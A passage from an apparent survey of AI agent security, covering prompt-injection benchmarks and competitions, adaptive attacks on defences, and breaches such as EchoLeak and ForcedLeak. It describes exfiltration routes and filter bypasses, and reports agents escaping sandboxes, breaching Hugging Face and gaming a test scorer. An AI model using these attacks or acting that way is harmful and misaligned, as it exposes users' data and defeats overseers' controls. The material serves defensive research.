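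They then built a safeguard that shows the model the plain-text descriptions and has it judge whether the request is safe before it can use the tools. Across four models, the average refusal rate rose from 23.8 to 70.6 percent, and the success rate of prompt injections fell from 25.6 to 2.5 percent. At least some of the weakness can therefore be repaired, although nearly 30 percent of harmful requests still got through.

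*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on five open models, with 384 harmful requests each. For requests that a model had refused in chat, the table shows how often it made an unsafe tool call when given a matching request with tools. It also shows the overall rates.

| Model | Did not refuse in chat | Unsafe call with tools | Unsafe call after refusing in chat |
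|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 24.7% | 54.4% | 51.9% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 24.0% | 28.9% | 22.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 56.5% | 35.4% | 28.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36.7% | 17.2% | 13.2% |
| Command R 7B | 33.3% | 11.2% | 9.8% |

Every model sometimes used tools to do what it had refused to do in chat. But the last column leaves out the reverse cases, in which a model didn't refuse in chat but made no unsafe tool call. In three of the five models, unsafe calls were less common overall than failures to refuse in chat. The two rates measure different things, since a chat answer that isn't a refusal may still be harmless, and a model that rarely uses tools will make few unsafe calls. Command R used a tool for only 11 percent of harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe.

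More recent commercial models show a narrower gap. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) tested models that accept images as well as text, and found that tools increased failures to refuse for every model on every set of requests. The failure rate rose by an average of 5.7 percentage points, a relative increase of 17.7 percent. For Claude Opus 4.6, it rose from 13.6 to 18.1 percent. Kumar and colleagues used different requests, so we can't tell from the two studies exactly how much the gap has shrunk.

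A model can also refuse in words after it has acted. Cartagena and Teixeira gave six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, simulated tools for jobs such as handling medical records. All six sometimes made a forbidden call and then ended with a refusal. The researchers scored only the final message, so some models may have fetched the records and then declined to pass them on. That would do little harm if the tool only reads data, but a refusal after a bank transfer comes too late. When instructed to check authorisation first, the models still did this 219 times, out of about 4,500 planned attempts to elicit forbidden calls.

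*Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026) compared how well the same models resisted prompt injection as browser agents and as coding agents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted all 140 handwritten attacks on multi-step browser tasks. As coding agents, they read "skill files", documents that explain how to do a job. The most successful kind of malicious skill file worked every time on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 79 percent of the time on GPT-5.4. Saban concludes that developers have hardened their models mainly against browser attacks, which have received the most attention. Malicious skill files may also be harder to defend against because an agent is supposed to follow skill files.

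Together, these experiments make it unsafe to assume a model that behaves well in chat will behave well as an agent. They provide less evidence about autonomy in the strict sense, because none of them compared the same agent with and without a person approving its actions.

### Agents that exceed their authority

An agent can also break security rules without being attacked. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that agents given hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them, or to make it look as if they had. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken extreme actions to gain long-term power.

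The Hugging Face break-in fits this description. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, and had reduced their usual safeguards. Without human direction, the agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and entered parts of Hugging Face's systems and of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the unauthorised message board in the week of July 7 to 13, and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their most common reason was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

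The design of the test contributed. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Many agents had already found the right answer by cheating, but wrongly believed the scorer would also check how they had found it, so they continued for days without improving their scores. OpenAI says most of the activity came from agents using exceptionally large amounts of reasoning. An agent that gave up sooner, or asked a person for help, would have done less harm.

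Tests of Anthropic's models are more encouraging. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* reports on more than 1,800 scenarios that Anthropic ran in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment for running an agent's code. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 percent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 percent. Mythos 5.2 is also Anthropic's most capable model for cybersecurity engineering, so more capable models are not necessarily more likely to exceed their limits. However, Mythos 5.2 suspected more often than earlier Claude models that it was being tested, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

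Such behaviour appears to be much rarer in ordinary work, where an agent seldom has to break a rule to finish a task. Anthropic found certain unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01 percent of the Mythos 5.1 completions it monitored, and all of these actions were aimed at finishing the user's task. At that rate, a million completions could still include up to 100 such actions, and how serious they were would depend on what the agent could access.

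### Autonomy and reach

People can decide what an agent is allowed to do regardless of how long it works unsupervised. For example, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of commercial products, reports that the browser agent ChatGPT Agent asks for approval before sensitive operations, while Perplexity's Comet, another browser agent, carries on by itself once a user has started it.

A calculation with invented figures shows how the two choices interact. Suppose a payment agent reads 1,000 fraudulent invoices a year and the model accepts 1 percent of them, or ten. If a person reviews every payment and catches nine of the ten, one goes through. The expected loss also depends on the largest payment the agent can make:

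| | Limit of £100 per payment | Limit of £10,000 per payment |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves each payment | £100 | £10,000 |
| The agent pays without approval | £1,000 | £100,000 |

The agent that pays without approval but has a low limit loses a tenth as much as the supervised agent with a high limit. Danger therefore depends on the limit as well as on autonomy. Because the two factors multiply, a company that both removes the approvals and raises the limit increases its expected loss a thousandfold. Companies have a reason to do both, since an agent that works alone is more useful if it can also do more.

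The calculation assumes that the limit holds. A bank can enforce a payment limit whatever the agent decides, but the agents in the July incident gained access that nobody had granted them. If an agent can find and exploit security flaws, what it can access depends on both the permissions people give it and how well the surrounding software enforces them.

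## Are more capable models harder or easier to attack?

Greater capability could make a model harder or easier to attack. A more capable model may be better at recognising a trick, but it is also better at carrying out instructions, including an attacker's. Researchers have tested this by running the same attacks against many models and comparing the success rates with the models' scores on ordinary tests of ability.

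### Two public competitions

Gray Swan, an AI security company, holds competitions in which members of the public win prizes for breaking AI agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on one from March and April 2025. Nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 simulated jobs, and more than 62,000 attempts succeeded. Participants got every model to produce every kind of forbidden behaviour tested. Attacks hidden in material the agent read, known as indirect injections, succeeded 27.1 percent of the time on average, compared with 5.7 percent for attacks typed directly into the chat.

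The organisers then replayed 4,700 of the successful attacks against 19 models. For most models, ten attacks per job were enough to cause a violation in nearly every job. These attacks had already worked on at least one model, so the result shows how well attacks transfer rather than how hard they were to find.

More capable models tended to resist attacks somewhat better, but with many exceptions. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini had similar abilities but very different attack success rates. GPT-4.5 was about ten times as large as GPT-4o and did much better on capability tests, but its resistance did not improve as much. Letting a model reason for longer helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet resist slightly better and hardly helped o3-mini at all.

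*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition limited to indirect injection. Its 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 attempts (3.2 percent) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5 percent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios of the main rounds and against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of them.

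In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker controls the text of one marketing email and must make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read, so that the user misses it. The attack succeeds only if the assistant's reply to the user also gives no sign that anything went wrong. Participants could read the whole conversation up to that point and knew exactly which tool call they had to cause. A real attacker would rarely have this information, so Dziemian and colleagues call their success rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single-turn attack.

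Other features of the competition lowered the rates, however. The attacker got only one turn, and the count includes failed drafts and attempts by beginners. Attacks also had to stay hidden to count, which excluded many that got the model to carry out the harmful action. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried it out in about 16 percent of attempts, roughly twice its official rate, and Claude Opus 4.5 in about 2 percent, four times its official rate. A skilled attacker who doesn't mind being discovered afterwards could therefore do better than the published figures suggest, although most attackers would know less than the participants did.

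Dziemian and colleagues measured capability with GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. The correlation between a model's score and its attack success rate was −0.31, on a scale from −1 to 1. Attacks succeeded slightly less often against more capable models, but a correlation this weak would explain only about a tenth of the variation between models. The p-value was 0.3, meaning that if capability and resistance were unrelated, chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong about 30 percent of the time. With 13 models, only a correlation stronger than about 0.55 would pass the usual test of significance, so the competition could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

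The pattern was clearer among models from one developer. Attacks succeeded 0.5 percent of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0 percent against the less capable Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3 percent against Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three. The pattern did not hold between developers. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, both scored around 85 percent on the science test, but their attack success rates were 8.5 and 4.8 percent. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its raw capability.

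Attacks also transferred unevenly between models. The 44 selected attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44 and 81 percent of the time. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker who doesn't know which model a company uses would therefore do best to develop attacks against the most resistant model available.

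### Instruction-following and security training

Commercial models differ in both ability and security training, and developers publish few details of the training. Chen and colleagues could separate the effects of the two because they tested open models before and after training them to ignore injections, using the method described earlier. Before that training, Llama 3.3 70B was the best of three Llama models at following instructions, and it had the highest attack success rate on every test they kept in the comparison. The training lowered the rate for all three models.

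Their results for other models fit the same pattern. The table shows how often each model completed ordinary tasks on AgentDojo, a test in which agents use simulated tools such as email and banking. It also shows how often a standard injection made the model do the attacker's task, whether or not it also did the user's.

| Model | User tasks completed, no attack | Attack success before training | Attack success after training |
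|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 43.3% | 3.4% | 0.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 56.7% | 4.9% | 1.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 59.8% | 14.7% | 1.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 89.7% | 26.7% | 2.2% |

Models that were better at their users' tasks also carried out the attacker's tasks more often. This is probably because an injection on AgentDojo requires a working tool call, and a model that fails at more than half of its user's tasks will also fail at many of the attacker's. When the injection required only a fixed phrase, both Qwen models produced it every time. So weak models seem secure partly because they are incompetent, and that protection disappears as models improve.

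Security training more than offset the effect of capability. After the same training, the most capable model in the table was easier to attack than the least capable, but harder to attack than any of the four had been before training. Four models from two families are a small sample, though, and the attacks were standard ones that did not adapt to the defence. Two models with similar security training were also tested against an attack that used the model's own gradients to search for effective text. Llama 3.3 70B still failed 47.1 percent of the time, compared with 20.7 percent for the smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

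Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *INFUSE*, tested 19 models as agents that work through a computer's command line. They planted 56 kinds of injection in places such as file names, configuration files and the output of programs, across 40 tasks. The average attack success rate was 19.6 percent. Size and capability had no consistent effect:

- The larger model was more resistant in the Llama pair (22.0 percent against 29.9) and the Gemma pair (13.8 against 18.7).
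- The larger model was less resistant among the Qwen2.5 models (25.7 percent against 20.9).
- GPT-5 had a rate of 26.3 percent, while the much smaller GPT-5-Nano had 8.4 percent. The newer GPT-5.4 had 12.6 percent.

GPT-5's thoroughness helped attackers as well as users. It often treated an injected instruction as a step the user's task required, carried it out, and then finished the task. It finished the user's task in 94.3 percent of attacked runs.

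Across models, the correlation between attack success and scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, was −0.28. This is about as weak as the competition's figure, and the plot behind it leaves out GPT-5 and GPT-5.4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest attack success rate in INFUSE, 3.2 percent, but only because a spending limit cut many of its runs short, and Nguyen and colleagues warn against reading the low rate as resistance. Attack success also depended on the software around the model. When they replayed 456 combinations of task and attack that had worked in Mini-SWE-Agent, the simple agent software used for the main tests, only 22.4 percent worked in the commercial coding agents Claude Code and Codex CLI with the same models.

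An older experiment kept the attack fixed and varied only the model. *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* (Rall, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) used variants of one injection to try to make an agent leak a company secret. The attack succeeded 72.4 percent of the time against Grok 4, one of the most capable models in the test, and never against GPT-5-Nano or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Qwen3-235B leaked the secret more often than the smaller Qwen3-32B (28.3 percent against 8.2), but the 405-billion-parameter Hermes 4 leaked it less often than the 70-billion version (0.1 percent against 6.0).

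These comparisons are consistent with two opposing effects. Skill at following instructions makes a model more useful to an attacker, but security training, which leading developers apply most heavily to their best models, can more than offset this. The comparisons do not support the claim that models become easier to trick in proportion to their capability. A developer who improved a model's abilities but neglected its security training would probably make it easier to attack.

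### How much recent models have improved

Developers now publish attack success rates in system cards, which report tests of a new model. In November 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 with results from a Gray Swan test that used especially strong attacks. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single attempt succeeded 4.7 percent of the time. With ten attempts, the chance that at least one succeeded was 33.6 percent, and with 100 it was 63 percent. Competing models had rates of up to 92 percent.

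Gray Swan later built a new benchmark from attacks submitted in its competitions. In June 2026, Anthropic reported the best result up to then on a Gray Swan test, for Claude Mythos 5. Opus 5 did better in July. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the July figures from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the generally available version of Mythos 5.1, gave results on an enlarged version of the benchmark.

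| Model | Version of the benchmark | Success in 1 attempt | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 3.1% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | September 2026 | 0.4% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 0.1% | 1.0% |

The two rows for Opus 5 show that the rate depends on the test as much as on the model. Between July and September, Gray Swan added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and the rate within 15 attempts more than doubled. The drop from 33.6 percent for Opus 4.5 within ten attempts to 0.7 percent for Fable 5.1 is therefore not an exact measure of progress, but it is hard to attribute so large a drop to the choice of attacks alone.

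OpenAI's results changed less over time. GPT-5.6 Sol, at 20.0 percent, was barely better than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, at 20.8 percent. The less capable versions of GPT-5.6 did worse, with Terra at 30.4 percent and Luna at 43.9 percent, so resistance rose with capability within this family. In the September test, the best model from another developer was Gemini 3.7 Flash at 9.2 percent, and most of the rest were between 24 and 53 percent.

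The comparison between companies is not completely even. Gray Swan ran the tests, but Anthropic chose to publish them and sells the winning models. The Claude models ran with classifiers that block certain dangerous requests, and when a classifier blocked a request, the older Opus 4.8 answered instead. This happened in 23 percent of Fable 5.1's runs but probably didn't affect the result, since attacks succeeded in one of the 1,653 runs that Opus 4.8 answered and four of the 5,471 that Fable 5.1 answered. Five successes are also too few to distinguish a rate of 0.1 percent from 0.05 percent.

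Models used in the competitions are at a disadvantage on such benchmarks because participants tailored attacks to them, so Anthropic now leaves those models out. The same effect may make new models look more secure than they are in other comparisons. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks, the attacks worked 45 percent of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 percent of the time against Gemini 3 Pro, but nobody had designed any of them for Gemini 3 Pro.

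### The model and the product around it

A company can also protect a model with separate software, so a product may resist attacks that would work on the model alone. Anthropic's prompt injection probes inspect the results of tool calls and flag anything that resembles an injected instruction before the model acts on it. Its "auto mode" also uses a classifier to block tool calls that look dangerous.

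The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded across 129 browser scenarios with both protections on. Without them, the attack success rate was 3.7 percent for Opus 5 and 0.93 percent for the less capable Sonnet 5. The headline therefore applies to the protected product, not to the model itself. Even for the product, zero successes in 129 scenarios are compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3 percent, assuming the scenarios are a fair sample of those an attacker might use.

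The September system card gives a similar comparison for coding agents. Gray Swan used earlier Claude models to train an automated attacker, Shade, on 40 scenarios, then gave it 200 attempts at each scenario against newer models. In all the results below, the models reasoned before acting.

| Model | Successful attempts, model alone | Scenarios broken, model alone | Successful attempts, with probes | Scenarios broken, with probes |
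|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |

Anthropic describes its Opus and Mythos classes as more capable than Sonnet 5, yet Sonnet 5 was by far the hardest to break in this table. On Gray Swan's July benchmark, Opus 5 was more resistant than Sonnet 5, with attack success rates of 2.0 and 5.9 percent respectively within 15 attempts. Fable 5.1 had the best result on the September benchmark but the worst in this table. The ranking of these three models by resistance depends on the test, so it makes little sense to ask whether a model is robust without naming the kind of agent and the attacker.

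Probes cut the rate of successful attempts against Fable 5.1 by more than three quarters, but the attacker still broke 18 of the 40 scenarios at least once. VentureBeat describes an earlier test of Claude Opus 4.6 in which safeguards helped less. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time, and the attacker succeeded within 200 attempts 78.6 percent of the time. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt figure to 57.1 percent. In a restricted coding environment, the model withstood all 200 attempts without safeguards.

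### What happens after many attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Here (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that every attempt fails. Gray Swan measured p at 4.7 percent for Opus 4.5. At that rate, the formula predicts a 38 percent chance of at least one success in ten attempts and a 99 percent chance in 100. The observed figures were 33.6 and 63 percent, so the attempts were not independent.

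One explanation is that some targets are much harder than others. Suppose that attacks never work on 37 percent of targets, and that each attempt on the rest works 7.5 percent of the time. The average for a single attempt is still 4.7 percent, but the predictions for repeated attempts change:

| Attempts | Independent attempts | Two groups of targets | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
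| 10 | 38% | 34% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% | 63% |

A mixture of easy and hard targets explains why the simple formula exaggerates. After several failures, an attacker is probably facing one of the harder targets, so the next attempt is less likely to succeed than the first. The formula also exaggerates for GPT-5.6 Sol. A success rate of 3.1 percent per attempt would imply 38 percent within 15 independent attempts, but the observed figure was 20.0 percent. The close fit does not prove that there are exactly two groups, because other mixtures would fit about as well. It also does not show that 37 percent of targets are immune, since an attacker might break some of them with 1,000 attempts or a better method.

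Even a low success rate per attack can lead to regular breaches, because agents read so much. Dziemian and colleagues note that a deployed agent may process thousands of outside inputs a day. Suppose, for illustration, that an assistant reads 2,000 documents a day and that one in 1,000 contains a competent attack. The assistant would then encounter 730 attacks a year. At a success rate of 3.1 percent, about 23 of them would work. At 0.1 percent, the expected number is 0.73, and if the attacks were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 52 percent. Even at the lower rate, a company with 100 such assistants would expect 73 successful attacks a year.

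The number of successful attacks equals the number an agent meets times the share that work, so greater use can cancel out greater resistance. On the July benchmark, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts a little over a third as often against Opus 5 as against Opus 4.8. If that improvement persuaded a company to let its agents read three times as much untrusted material, it would have about as many successful attacks as before. The claim that danger grows with capability is therefore more plausible as a claim about how people use better models than as a claim about how easily the models are fooled.

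Average success rates also hide how much attacks differ. An average of 0.1 percent could mean that every attack works once in 1,000 tries, or that one attack in 1,000 works nearly every time. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. An attacker who finds such an attack can reuse it. Anthropic gives the example of one email sent to 1,000 inboxes, which could compromise every agent that summarises it. But the reruns repeated the original scenario exactly, and an attack would probably work less often on people whose mailboxes and requests differ.

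Outside a test, an attacker also has to find an attack that works without seeing how the agent responds. Anthropic points out that attackers usually don't know the details of the target system, and that each failed attempt may give them away. If anyone can buy access to the product, an attacker could get around this by practising on a private copy.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

A defence can score well because it is strong or because the test attacks were weak. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, examined this with 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get forbidden answers). The defences used four kinds of technique, including warnings added to the prompt and training on known attacks. They included Spotlighting and the method of Chen and colleagues, both described earlier. Most of the original papers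 had reported attack success rates near zero.

Those papers had generally used a fixed list of old attacks, or an automatic method not adapted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used adaptive attacks instead. An adaptive attacker knows how the defence works, tries an attack, scores the result, and uses the score to choose the next one. The researchers automated this cycle with gradients, reinforcement learning, or a search that keeps and alters the most promising attacks. They also held a contest with more than 500 human participants. The attack success rate rose above 90 percent for most of the defences. The contest participants succeeded in every scenario they were given, while the fixed attacks succeeded in none of them.

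Nasr and colleagues deliberately set a high standard for defences. They assumed that the attacker knows the system's design, as security engineers normally do, because designs leak and a defence that depends on secrecy then fails. They also gave the attacker plenty of computing power, since they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much computing that would take. They argue that a defence which fails after a day on a cluster of graphics processors does not offer protection comparable to cryptography. They are right, but a defence can still be worth having if it makes an attack cost more than the attacker would gain. They also tested each defence separately, while companies usually combine several.

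In INFUSE, adding explicit warnings to the prompt cut the average success rate of fixed attacks from 58.2 to 14.3 percent on a set of especially vulnerable tasks. But all the defences of this kind that Nasr and colleagues tested failed once attackers could adapt to them, so the lower figure probably applies only to attackers who don't adapt.

Anthropic cites the study as a reason for using Shade in addition to fixed benchmarks. Shade only partly meets the standard. Gray Swan trained it on the same 40 scenarios used in the test, an advantage no real attacker would have. But that training was against earlier Claude models, and Gray Swan ran Shade unchanged against Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, so it never learned from their weaknesses. An attacker trained directly against those models might have done better.

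Automated attackers are likely to improve along with the models they are built from. Benchmarks made of old attacks cannot measure this, because they test each year's better models against the same attacks.

### Schneier and his readers on Opus 5

Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan had earlier written that prompt injection might be unsolvable in current models. On July 31, 2026, Schneier responded to the Opus 5 figures, writing that preventing prompt injection is known to be "impossible in the general case", but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. Both can be true because a developer can block nearly all of the attacks in a benchmark without any guarantee of blocking the next one.

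A reader using the name A Nonny Bunny questioned whether anyone knows that the general case is impossible. The reader objected that the paper Schneier had linked to is about jailbreaks, not injections, and does not prove that injections are unavoidable. The reader found it plausible that models that process everything as one stream of tokens will always be somewhat confused about which tokens to trust, but thought that other architectures might not be. This is consistent with the published impossibility proofs, none of which rules out a model that keeps instructions and data separate.

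Another reader, Clive Robinson, defended Schneier with an argument from information theory. He argued that two parties who share information that an observer lacks can always hide a message in ordinary-looking communication, so no filter placed before or after a model can catch every injection. Ball and colleagues proved a similar theorem about an attacker and a model that share a secret key. Both concern filters outside the model, not whether the model will obey a hidden message once it has read it. Robinson's argument also assumes shared information, but most injections in the competitions were written in plain language, with no secret shared in advance.

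Robinson also made a practical argument that doesn't depend on any theorem. A model's parameters stay the same until its developer releases a new version, so an attack that works today will keep working until then. Training a large model is expensive, so he expected months or even years between versions. Anthropic released Opus 5 in July and Fable 5.1 in September, which suggests a shorter interval for companies that always use the newest model. Developers can also block a known attack sooner by updating probes and other filters without retraining the model, but only if someone has noticed and reported the attack.

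## Do real breaches come from the model or from the software around it?

Benchmarks measure how often a model follows an attacker's instructions, but an attacker can also ignore the model and look for a mistake in the software around it. Bruce Schneier predicted in 2020 that most attackers would do this. His *Attacking Machine Learning Systems* (Schneier on Security) considers an attacker who wants an image classifier to mistake a turtle for a gun. The attacker could design an adversarial example, but it would be far easier to hack into the computer and swap the labels "turtle" and "gun".

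Schneier drew the lesson from cryptography. Researchers have broken many ciphers, but outside a few special cases, attackers bypass encryption by exploiting the software, computers and people around it. He thought the comparison was limited because machine learning was much less mathematically sound than cryptography. He also thought that giving a model hostile input was safer for the attacker than breaking into a network, because it uses the system as intended. That advantage has grown since 2020, as anyone who can email an AI assistant's user may be able to give the assistant hostile input.

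### How one email got through Copilot

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs an attack that researchers at Aim Security developed against Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's email and company files. The attacker only had to send an email. Microsoft used a classifier to catch prompt injections, but the email got past it by looking like a normal request to a colleague. When the user later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents, followed the email's instructions, and put confidential details into the web address of an image.

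Two conventional safeguards should then have kept the data inside the company. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it missed one way of writing them. A second safeguard allowed the user's browser to load images automatically only from approved sites. One of these sites was a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address it received, and it passed the data to the attacker's server.

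The attack needed both a deceived model and faulty safeguards. If Copilot had ignored the email, no data would have leaked. If the Teams service had refused the request, the attacker would have needed the user to click a link. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, a month before Aim published its findings, and reported no evidence that anyone had used it against a customer.

### Eight cases sorted by cause

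The table compares EchoLeak with seven other cases. Codes beginning with CVE refer to entries in a public catalogue of software flaws.

| Case | What the attacker needed | What failed | Status | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | To send an email | Model, link filter and list of approved sites | Demonstration | Microsoft changed its servers |
| ShadowLeak, ChatGPT Deep Research | To send an email | Model and permissions | Demonstration | OpenAI changed its service |
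| ForcedLeak, Salesforce Agentforce | To fill in a public form and control an expired web domain | Model and control of trusted domains | Demonstration | Salesforce enforced a list of trusted addresses and secured the domain |
| ShareLeak, Microsoft Copilot Studio (CVE-2026-21520) | To submit a form | Model and handling of form input | Demonstration | Microsoft issued a patch |
| MS-Agent (CVE-2026-2256) | To get hostile text in front of the agent | Model and command filter | Reported flaw | No patch when the flaw became public |
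| Cursor (CVE-2026-22708) | To get hostile text in front of the agent | Model and approval check | Demonstration | Cursor asks for approval in more cases |
| Claude for Chrome | A malicious extension in the same browser | Conventional code | Demonstration | The extension needs to check that clicks are real |
| LiteLLM | Stolen publishing credentials | Supply chain | Real attack | The package registry removed the malicious versions |

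In ForcedLeak, a stranger hid instructions in a form that businesses use to collect sales enquiries. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*, the attack also relied on an expired domain. Salesforce told Salesforce Ben, a news site about its products, that its patches stop agents from sending output to untrusted addresses. The patches therefore limit where an agent can send data, but they don't make the model less likely to follow hidden instructions.

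MS-Agent, an open-source framework for building agents, had a similar combination of flaws. *MS-Agent does not properly sanitize commands sent to its shell tool* (2026), an advisory from CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the reporting of flaws, explains that the framework checked commands against a list of forbidden patterns before running them. Attackers could get past this check by rewording a command. Prompt injection could make the agent issue the reworded command, but the faulty filter let it run.

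Cursor is a program for writing code with an agent. Users could let the agent run commands from an approved list by itself, but some commands built into the operating system's command line ran even though they weren't on the list. These commands could change settings so that an approved command did something else. Lisichkin (2026), in *The Agent Security Paradox*, notes that researchers had described the underlying technique in 2020, when using it generally required direct access to the victim's machine. With an agent, hostile text in a web page could be enough. So a conventional weakness that had been mostly theoretical became dangerous once a model could be made to exploit it. MITRE's *CVE-2026-22708* (2026), the official record of the vulnerability, lists no known exploitation.

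ShadowLeak depended less on faulty code. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes the attack, in which an email with hidden instructions made ChatGPT's research agent find sensitive messages and include the data in a request to the attacker's website. The agent had permission to read the mailbox and open web pages, so it could do this without bypassing an access control. The attack is an example of Willison's lethal trifecta.

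The attack on Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, didn't need to deceive the model. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that researchers at Manifold Security found another extension could start any of nine built-in tasks by faking a click, because Claude's extension never checked whether a click came from the user. If the user had also turned on "Act without asking", the fake click could make the assistant read private email without any visible warning. A missing check on a click is an ordinary programming mistake, although Constantin presents this as one of four attacks in July 2026 that share the same flaw.

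The LiteLLM case is the only one of the eight in which criminals attacked real users. LiteLLM is a package that lets programs use models from many companies. In March 2026, the criminals published two versions of it containing malicious code. The code stole credentials and installed a backdoor, according to Schaumann's *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7* (2026). LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that the company used when building its software. Integrity360's *When Security Scanners Become the Weapon* reports that a compromised copy of Trivy had stolen the credential LiteLLM used to publish packages. The same could have happened to a package that had nothing to do with AI.

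In six of the eight cases, the attacker had to deceive a model, which is evidence against Schneier's prediction. In most of those six, the attacker also exploited an error in conventional code or configuration, so a table listing only one cause per case would be misleading. The one attack by criminals fits his prediction well. But eight prominent cases are not a representative sample, and most of them come from companies that were looking for ways to manipulate agents.

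When both the model and the software around it fail, vendors can often stop the attack by fixing the software, but attackers can then look for another route. Hackread's *You can't patch your way out of prompt injection* reports that Microsoft's patch for ShareLeak closed one vulnerability, but the people who discovered it could still steer an agent towards exposing data through Outlook. In June 2026, a year after EchoLeak was published, researchers at Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, another attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026) explains that SearchLeak combined a prompt injection in a search link with flaws that included a timing error in how the product displayed web content. Unlike EchoLeak, it required the user to click the link.

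### Counts of flaws

*LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) studied 295 GitHub security advisories that mentioned language-model software. It found no new kind of coding weakness. The most common flaws were familiar, such as failing to stop an input from running as code.

The researchers then read 100 of the advisories to see how the flaws could be exploited. They classed 44 as supply-chain risks, 20 as giving a model too much power and 18 as prompt injection. Of the 100, 37 fitted more than one category. Labels that describe only the coding error don't show this overlap. For example, Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-21520* (2026) lists the Copilot Studio flaw as command injection, a label that also covers flaws in programs without any model.

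The study supports Schneier's view that AI products contain many ordinary bugs. It cannot show that models cause fewer problems than code, because it uses GitHub's advisories, which cover flaws in software packages. If a model readily follows instructions in hostile text but no package has a specific error, the problem may not appear in any advisory.

### Counts of incidents

Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, collected 199 incidents from January 2025 to October 2026 in which an agent's own action caused harm or achieved an attacker's goal. The causes of demonstrated attacks and real harm barely overlap:

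| | Incidents | No attacker | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that researchers demonstrated on products | 89 | 1 | 76 |
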